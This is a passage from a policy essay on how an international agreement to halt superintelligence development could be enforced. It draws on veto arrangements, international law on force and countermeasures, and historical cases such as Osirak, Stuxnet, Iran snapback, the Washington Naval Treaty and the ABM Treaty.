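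The conditions leave one opening for misuse. Since the draft presumes that any unauthorised project beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, even a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as grounds for military action. The attacker would still have to show that a strike was necessary and proportionate, but it would initially judge this itself. Limiting force to projects far above the limits, or to cases where a state has expelled inspectors, would make the threat narrower and more believable.

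### When the accused has a veto

The Executive Council needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, a finding that it had broken the agreement, or a call for sanctions against it. It could do the same for an ally. Any other member could ask for an inspection but would have no vote.

Protective Actions don't need the Council's permission. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could still sabotage the site on what it considered credible evidence. If China then asked the Council to rule the sabotage unnecessary, the United States could veto that ruling. China could do the same with the roles reversed. In a dispute between the two leading powers, either could therefore veto most of the draft's mild measures, but the most dangerous ones would remain available.

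Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this power because no agreement could work without them and because a small council can act quickly. Besides challenge inspections, both countries would have inspectors at declared data centres, receive everything the technical body learns and use their own intelligence services.

Vetoing an inspection might itself be evidence of a forbidden project, depending on how often innocent governments do it. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that a site contains a forbidden project, as after the first alarm in the earlier example, and that a guilty government always refuses an inspection. If innocent governments refuse 20 percent of the time, to protect military secrets, a refusal raises the chance to 47 percent. If they refuse 60 percent of the time, it raises the chance only to 23 percent. Neither probability is high enough to justify bombing the site.

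Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The accused country can protect secrets by limiting what inspectors see, and it has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them into the site. If the Council later finds a violation, it can ask the conference of all members to suspend the violator's rights or recommend collective measures. The most serious cases go to the United Nations.

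The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can find by majority vote that a country has broken its obligations, and no country has a veto. The Board can withdraw technical help and recommend suspending the country's membership privileges, but suspension requires a two-thirds vote of the General Conference of all members. For anything stronger, the Board has to refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto sanctions, including sanctions against themselves. An accused great power could therefore block UN sanctions but not a public finding by the Board. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China block both findings and penalties. Roberts thought the success of Security Council enforcement would depend on whether the major powers valued arms control enough to cooperate.

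The chemical weapons rule would not work in a council of two, because excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone. A larger council is one solution, though Washington and Beijing would be reluctant to let others outvote them. They could also give each other a yearly quota of inspections that needed no approval. The draft's ceiling of 20 challenge inspections a year could become such a quota. An expert panel that could publish findings but not impose penalties would give other governments more impartial evidence to act on than American or Chinese intelligence. Both powers could keep their veto over sanctions, which might make the panel easier to accept.

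### Whether enforcement would be legal

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) responds to technology leaders' warnings about AI by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Vöneky, who also wants treaties, thinks that lawyers can turn any agreed red line into fairly watertight rules, but that political will is missing.

In *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, Browne (2026) is more sceptical about great powers. In 2016, a tribunal in The Hague rejected China's claims in the South China Sea. China called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" and increased pressure on its neighbours. Browne sees no prospect of an arms control agreement between the United States and China on powerful AI, because China would regard one as containment. The maritime case is good evidence that a court ruling can't restrain a great power by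 itself, but it is weaker evidence about an agreement that both powers wanted, since China rejected that tribunal's authority from the start.

Several penalties would raise few legal problems. A country may generally stop selling chips to another unless it has promised otherwise, for instance in a trade agreement. The law of countermeasures also allows an injured state to suspend some of its obligations to a violator until the violator complies. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, its measures must be proportionate to the injury, and it may not use force. Lawyers disagree about how far states that are not directly injured can take such measures. An AI treaty could reduce this uncertainty by declaring that a serious violation injures every member.

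Manheim proposes penalties that exceed what a defector gained. These would be difficult to justify as countermeasures, because countermeasures are meant to secure compliance. Members could still agree to heavier economic penalties in the treaty itself. They could also suspend their own restraint after a serious breach. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, and disarmament treaties are the standard example.

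The UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. According to Just Security, the International Court of Justice has applied this prohibition to every kind of weapon. A cyberattack that physically destroyed a data centre would therefore probably count as force, but one that only corrupted a training run would be harder to classify.

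The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack, but a training run months from completion isn't an attack, and it may never lead to one. After Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter.

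Supporters of stronger enforcement reply that the usual test would require states to wait until they could no longer defend themselves. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and colleagues describe threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive", a description the article rejects. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, suggests that the major powers announce that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and act in self-defence. Such an announcement could make their threat clearer and more credible without making it lawful.

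According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026), a panel of international lawyers at the October 2026 conference discussed the risks of stretching self-defence to cover perceived future threats. The panel was about recent uses of force in general, not AI, but the concern applies here. If the United States had the right to bomb a Chinese data centre because of what it might produce in a year, China could claim the same right against American ones. The self-defence argument would be strongest when an AI system was nearly complete, but by then there might be little time left to act.

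Under the MIRI draft, members would agree in advance that justified Protective Actions are not aggression. That might help politically, but the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties, and a government could withdraw its consent when an attack was imminent.

Countries that never sign would have even less reason to accept the draft's rules, since a treaty generally creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Members could deny them chips but could not claim that a forbidden training run there broke the agreement. The Security Council, however, can impose duties on all UN members. In 2004 it required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on superintelligence would provide a much firmer legal basis for sanctions, and for force if the Council authorised it. But any of the five permanent members could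 veto the resolution, or later block its enforcement against itself.

A member could also try to escape its obligations by leaving. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, the country would remain a possible target of Protective Actions. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years earlier. But a country that gave notice and then refused to surrender 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run the size of Astra's in five months, well before its membership ended.

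## How enforcement has worked against weaker states

Since the 1980s, stronger states have used trade bans, sabotage, bombing and invasion to keep weaker ones from acquiring nuclear or chemical weapons. Most of these efforts concerned the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. The table covers the main cases except Iran, which needs longer discussion.

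| Case | Limit | How others found out | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel's own rule that no hostile neighbour may get the bomb | Iraq bought the reactor openly | Israeli air strike | Loss of the reactor, then a secret programme |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | UN ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles | Inspectors, satellites, defectors | Sanctions, air strikes, invasion | Disarmament, which few governments believed |
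| North Korea, from 1992 | NPT | Inspectors' samples | Sanctions, mixed with offers of aid | First nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya, 2003 | NPT | Intelligence and an intercepted ship | Long-standing sanctions, perhaps fear of attack | End of the nuclear programme |
| Syria, 2007 | NPT duty to declare a reactor | Israeli intelligence | Israeli air strike | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Syria, 2012–2018 | No use of chemical weapons, later no possession | Videos, medical samples, UN inspectors | Threatened strikes, later limited ones | Removal of 1,300 tonnes, then further attacks |

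### Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad within minutes. Iraq never replaced it, but the raid did not end Iraq's pursuit of a nuclear weapon. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without committing the money or people it would need. After the raid Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium, a slower route but one that was easier to hide. By one widely cited estimate, its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

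Nobody knows what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Saddam was at war with Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. But the raid drove the work into secrecy, and IAEA inspectors missed it even though they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre. The programme ended only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war.

The UN Security Council then ordered Iraq to disarm and kept an embargo in place until it did. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Over the next few years the inspectors supervised the destruction of most of what they found. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991, but could not produce records of the destruction that satisfied the inspectors.

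This gap in the records helped lead to war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and told the Security Council in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Sanctions and inspections had worked, but the states enforcing them did not believe it. A state that had secretly dismantled its AI chips might also struggle to prove that none were left.

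### North Korea and Libya

North Korea admitted inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more. Other governments therefore had 14 years' warning before the country's first nuclear test but failed to prevent it.

In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border. The United States instead offered fuel oil and two civilian reactors in return for a freeze. North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years. The deal collapsed after the United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea left the NPT the following year. UN sanctions since 2006 have been severe, but China has never cut off enough trade to endanger the North Korean government. In 2024 Russia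 vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. Researchers estimate that North Korea now has around 50 warheads.

Libya was under American and UN sanctions for years. The UN had imposed its sanctions over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie. Libya secretly bought centrifuge parts for a nuclear weapons programme from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003 Libyan officials approached Britain about giving up the programme, and in October Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi renounced the programme in December, and American aircraft began flying the equipment out within weeks.

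American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programme, but the fear of invasion may only have hastened a decision that sanctions had already made likely. Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, and it wanted foreign investment in its oil industry. Gaddafi also gave up little, because much of the equipment was still in crates and Libya had few people who could use it. He kept a hidden stock of mustard gas, which the new government found and declared after his fall in 2011.

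### Syria

In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building in the Syrian desert. They showed a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, that closely resembled North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon. Israel asked the United States to bomb it, but President George W. Bush preferred diplomacy, so Israel attacked alone on 6 September. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that he had lost anything that called for retaliation. Syria cleared the site, but the IAEA later found traces of uranium there and concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

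The strike seems to have ended the project. Syria depended on foreign engineers, had no known second site, and fell into civil war in 2011. Iraq had many more trained scientists when it lost Osirak, which may be why it could start again by another route.

Syria's chemical weapons were harder to eliminate because the government was already using them. In August 2012 President Barack Obama said moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a red line. That wording left room for small attacks, and several followed without an American military response. A year later the Syrian army killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The British Parliament voted against joining a strike, and Obama asked Congress for approval he seemed unlikely to get.

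Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and handed over the last of them in June 2014. The threat of force, together with pressure from an ally that wanted to avoid a strike, probably removed more of the chemicals than a few days of bombing would have.

However, Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons, or had made more. It dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 and sarin on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved, but this did not deter a chlorine attack that killed more than 40 people in Douma a year later. The United States, Britain and France then bombed three sites. Investigators have confirmed no attack on that scale since, but by then Assad had nearly won the war around Damascus and had less use for the weapons. Russia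 protected Syria throughout, and in November 2017 it vetoed renewal of the body that had found the Syrian government responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack.

### Iran before the bombing

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for power stations, or to about 90 percent for weapons. From 2006 the Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching and imposed sanctions when it didn't. In 2009 Western governments exposed a second secret plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow.

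Stuxnet was a computer program meant to slow Iran's uranium enrichment without a war. The United States and Israel reportedly wrote it, though neither has officially admitted doing so. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some of them broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers around the world.

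The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, was soon producing more enriched uranium than before, and had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2015. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), found the evidence of any serious delay inconclusive and thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing its weaknesses. Others guess that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by a year or more. Any estimate of the delay is uncertain because nobody outside the programme can say how fast it would otherwise have grown.

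Sanctions hurt Iran more. American and European measures cut its oil exports by more than half between 2011 and 2013. In July 2015 Iran accepted a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment. By American estimates, the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to a year. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions.

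The United States broke this arrangement in May 2018, when President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) dates Iran's first verified breaches to July 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By 2023 an American official estimated that Iran could produce enough uranium for one bomb in about 12 days. Critics of the deal had complained that its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, but after the American withdrawal Iran began exceeding them four years after the deal was reached.

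### How snapback worked

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. They therefore made sure that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal included a four-step process, called snapback, for restoring the earlier UN sanctions.

1. Any party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments.
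2. This started a 30-day clock, during which the Council had to consider a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions.
3. Like any substantive resolution, this one needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.
4. If the Council did not adopt it within the 30 days, all the old sanctions returned.

A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure it could only veto continued relief, so Iran's friends could not protect it. Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to continue the relief (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by about six months failed a week later. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September in New York (28 September in Europe).

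The United States had tried to trigger snapback in August 2020 and failed. The remaining parties replied that it had left the deal and could no longer use its provisions, and the UN Secretary-General took no action. In 2025 Iran, Russia and China argued similarly that the Europeans could not use snapback because they had broken their own commitments. The Congressional Research Service reports that the dispute was still continuing in the Security Council in September 2026. Although snapback could restore the legal duty to impose sanctions, it could not make Russia and China comply.

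The Europeans also faced a deadline, because the snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They offered to extend it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its enriched uranium. When the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend an arrangement to restart cooperation that it had made with the IAEA that month.

A similar rule would suit an AI halt when the violator is a small country. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could protect a client state by vetoing sanctions. Neither could do this if a member's access to chips lapsed after a complaint unless the Council voted to continue it. But either could then cut off an innocent country out of spite. The rule also works only on a country that has already received something it would hate to lose.

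### What the bombing achieved

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined later that month, attacking Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Davenport noted in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) that neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The table gives the estimates she collected, followed by one that Al-Monitor (2025) attributed to the director of the CIA and one from Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

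| Who | When | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | A delay of "maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Enrichment could resume in a "matter of months" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | A delay of "many years" |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Director of the CIA | June 2025 | "Years" to recover |
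| US intelligence, through unnamed sources | May 2026 | 9 to 12 months to a bomb, up from 3 to 6 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding three large plants could take years, while running a few hundred centrifuges in a tunnel might take months. Iran had also lost its plant for making the uranium metal a bomb needs, one reason the CIA's director gave for his longer estimate. The last row gives the time Iran would need to make one bomb if it decided to, and the bombing added about half a year to that time.

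The gain is so small because Iran probably still has its most valuable material. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. The agency believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. According to Davenport's account of the strikes, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told senators that American bombs could not destroy the facilities there.

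In another respect, the bombing has worked better than the pessimists expected. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, according to *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The programme could supposedly restart within months, but 16 months later it had not visibly done so. Iran may fear another attack, or it may be working where satellites can't see. The Congressional Research Service calls the effect on enrichment "unclear".

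The attacks also caused inspectors to lose sight of the programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran refuses access to the bombed sites until the war is permanently over. The IAEA says it therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to weapons. The 2015 deal had delayed Iran longer than the bombing did, by about nine months compared with about six, though the first figure is for producing uranium for a bomb and the second is for building a finished weapon. The deal had also given inspectors more access.

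War resumed on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had held talks that Omani mediators called productive. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that there was no indication Iran had restarted sensitive nuclear work. The strikes mostly targeted conventional forces, and the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb did not change.

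Attempts to turn military pressure into an agreement have failed so far. The draft of a June memorandum called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, at minimum, and for the United States to waive sanctions, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over who controls the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In July, American intelligence analysts thought further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

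In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. Iran's president said he was open to new talks, though Iran wants compensation and a guarantee against further attacks, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*.

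The war also hurt the enforcer. Iran choked off traffic through the strait, and energy prices rose around the world. After the Republicans lost the Senate in November, Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war", as quoted in JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026). Trump said he would do it again, but a later president might hesitate, and a government planning a violation would take that into account.

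In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined the known attacks on nuclear programmes from the Second World War to 2007, whose targets were Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. They found that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, but that the circumstances that helped them succeed seemed unlikely to apply to Iran. Four target countries are too few for precise statistics. The record also probably makes bombing look more effective than it would be against a typical violator, because states choose which programmes to attack. Israel bombed single reactors that it expected to destroy, while the United States did not attack North Korea's programme.

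### States that never started

A list of famous cases consists of states that threats failed to stop, and leaves out governments that considered building nuclear weapons and decided against it. If fear of punishment stopped those governments, deterrence worked best in their cases, but there is little evidence of them.

Suppose that 40 governments would build a bomb if nobody objected. The threat of sanctions deters 36 of them. The other four go ahead and face sanctions, and one of them then gives up. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would give a success rate of 25 percent, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 37 of the 40. But the record would look the same if the 36 had never wanted a bomb and the threat had deterred nobody.

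Nicholas Miller tried to separate these possibilities in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). American law began to require such sanctions in 1976 and 1977. If the threat worked, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection should then have become less likely to start a weapons programme, relative to less dependent countries. Miller found this pattern in data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He also compiled a record of American sanctions against nuclear programmes and found that since the late 1970s they had failed to stop programmes already under way. Only isolated governments with little to lose still started weapons programmes.

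South Korea and Taiwan, both of which Miller studied in detail, had secret nuclear weapons programmes in the 1970s. Both governments gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure because they relied on the United States for their defence. Neither case became as well known as North Korea's, because neither ended in a nuclear test or a war.

Selection creates the opposite problem in studies of the NPT. States that don't want nuclear weapons are more likely to join, so the treaty could look effective without changing anyone's behaviour. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) addressed this with data from 1970 to 2000. It estimated how inclined each government already was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The estimate can't capture everything about a government's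 inclinations, but the finding is some evidence that the treaty does more than attract countries with no interest in the bomb.

### American power or the treaty

In August 2026 the Washington Free Beacon editorial *The Perils of Pausing AI* used the NPT's record to argue against a similar treaty for AI, which Sebastian Mallaby had proposed in *Foreign Affairs*. It points out that there were five recognised nuclear powers when states ratified the NPT, and that four more countries have acquired the bomb since. It argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the bomb's spread. Most American allies went without nuclear weapons because they expected the United States to defend them. Israel built its own when American support was uncertain, and many South Koreans now want their country to do the same.

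The editorial is right that alliances matter, and Miller's findings support this. The four countries it counts are weaker evidence against the NPT than they seem, because only North Korea joined the treaty, cheated and ended up with nuclear weapons, out of about 190 members. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and Israel probably had a bomb before the treaty took effect. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

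American power and the treaty also worked together. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration and helped reveal the extent of Iraq's programme. The treaty gave Washington a rule it could ask other countries to help enforce, while American markets and troops gave countries a reason to obey. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes despite American protection, so protection alone wasn't enough. North Korea and Pakistan are evidence that rules without leverage aren't enough either. A treaty on AI would probably have little effect on weaker states unless the United States and China were willing to use their power to support it.

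### A forbidden cluster in a small country

The condition most likely to hold for AI is that weaker states depend on the enforcers. North Korea could mine its own uranium and build a reactor to a British design from the 1950s, but no small country can make frontier AI chips. If the United States, China and the few countries that host chipmakers agreed on an embargo, a country without these chips could not start. But a rich Gulf state could easily afford 100,000 H100s, which cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Several such states already have large data centres or are building them. An embargo imposed after the chips arrived would mainly prevent expansion and repairs.

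The enforcers would also need to agree. China sustained North Korea and Russia shielded Syria. If Washington and Beijing both wanted the halt, a small violator would be in a weaker position than North Korea or Syria, because it would have nowhere else to buy chips. If one of them protected the violator's project, enforcement would become a dispute between the two great powers.

Retaliation is a smaller worry with most small countries, but some countries with weak economies are in a strong military position. North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Iran disrupted the world's oil supply without any. Bombing a data centre in one of these countries could have far worse consequences than bombing the Syrian reactor did.

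A large data centre is a fixed building full of foreign equipment that its owner can't replace, so as a target it resembles that reactor more than Iran's tunnels. But its most valuable product, a trained model, is easier to save than enriched uranium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Iran may have moved its 440 kilograms of uranium to safety once, but engineers could copy a model to ten countries in an afternoon, so a strike has to come before training produces anything worth copying.

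Enforcers may not have enough time to respond to a violation. About six months passed between Israel's discovery of the Syrian reactor and the air strike, and that was a fast decision by a single government with excellent intelligence. A training run the size of Astra's would take 100,000 H100s about five months. In most of the nuclear cases, enforcers had years, which they spent on talks, sanctions and deliberation. To enforce a halt against a small country, they would therefore need to keep large clusters out, or under constant inspection, long before anyone suspected a violation.

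A firm acting without its government's approval is the easiest case, since the police can close the building and arrest the staff. But governments sometimes look away. The Khan network supplied nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya for well over a decade, and Pakistan's president pardoned Khan the day after he confessed on television in 2004. An AI company with powerful friends at home could expect similar treatment, and other states would then have to pressure the host government.

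### When one failure is too many

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked fairly well by ordinary standards, and the world has so far survived their failures. North Korea's arsenal is dangerous, but other countries can deter its use, as they do with every other nuclear power. Supporters of a halt believe superintelligence would be different, because the first one that nobody can control might leave no one able to respond. On that premise, the halt would fail if even one country evaded it, as North Korea evaded nuclear controls.

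Ordinary success rates look inadequate for enforcing a halt over decades. If a regime had a 90 percent chance of stopping each serious attempt, its chance of stopping ten independent attempts would be about 35 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each, it would be about 90 percent. Reducing the number of attempts also helps. With only two attempts, even the 90 percent regime would have an 81 percent chance of stopping both. Miller's study suggests that sanctions are most effective at deterring states before they start, which would reduce the number of attempts.

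A violation of the limits would not necessarily produce superintelligence, so enforcers might get several chances to stop the same project. Suppose they had a 70 percent chance of catching it at each of three stages: chip purchases, early experiments and the main training run. Only 2.7 percent of projects would get through all three. The real figure would be higher, because a government that could hide 100,000 chips from inspectors would probably also be good at hiding what it did with them.

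## How arms control has worked between equals

Neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres, as Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, without risking nuclear war. Sanctions between them would hurt both. When the members of an agreement are too strong to coerce one another, the usual penalty for cheating is reciprocity, meaning that the other side stops restraining itself too. Iklé doubted that restoring the balance in this way would deter anyone, but great powers have relied on reciprocity since the 1920s, sometimes successfully.

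### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits on the three biggest navies to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

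Neither treaty provided for inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that governments didn't think they needed them because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow the work. The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but agreed on none. A country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers, or an airliner factory into a bomber factory, and only intrusive inspections would have revealed the change.

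Outsiders could count ships more easily than they could weigh them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, report that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. They also list two American aircraft carriers that weighed about 36,000 tons instead of 33,000, although Washington claimed that another clause allowed the difference. Their most dramatic example is the Japanese battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in November 1937, almost a year after the treaties had stopped binding the country, so it was not a violation.

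An overweight cruiser gave its owner little advantage, and nobody left the treaties over one. Japan left because it no longer accepted a smaller fleet than those of Britain and the United States. It gave the required two years' notice in December 1934. The other navies then agreed on a new treaty with an "escalator clause", which let them build bigger ships if an outsider did, and in 1938 they used it to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons. When Yamato entered service in December 1941, its true size of more than 60,000 tons was still a secret. But Japan's notice had given the United States seven years to start building, and the United States had far more shipyards.

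### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites against nuclear missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Two years later they cut this to one site each. Both governments expected that a nationwide defence would make the other build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty also restricted large radars, because they take longer to build than the other parts of a nationwide defence. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, so they would be poorly placed to guide interceptors protecting the interior.

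In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed that it would track satellites. Soviet documents later suggested that planners had known the site broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and had chosen it because building in the far north would cost more. The radar was of little use by itself, because a nationwide missile defence would also have needed a large force of interceptors. Those would have taken years to deploy, and American satellites could have observed the work.

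The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation rather than building a forbidden radar of its own. It later refused to conclude a treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. The Soviet government also wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty because President Reagan had begun a large research programme on missile defence. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated.

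The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. Patience worked in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the radar was still unfinished after six years of argument, so waiting did the United States little harm.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States, its strongest member, no longer wanted it. In 2002 the United States withdrew, after giving six months' notice, to build missile defences against countries such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, a consequence the United States had decided it could accept.

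### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine can look much like one that grows it for a bomb. A member can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action there.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after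 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992 but never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

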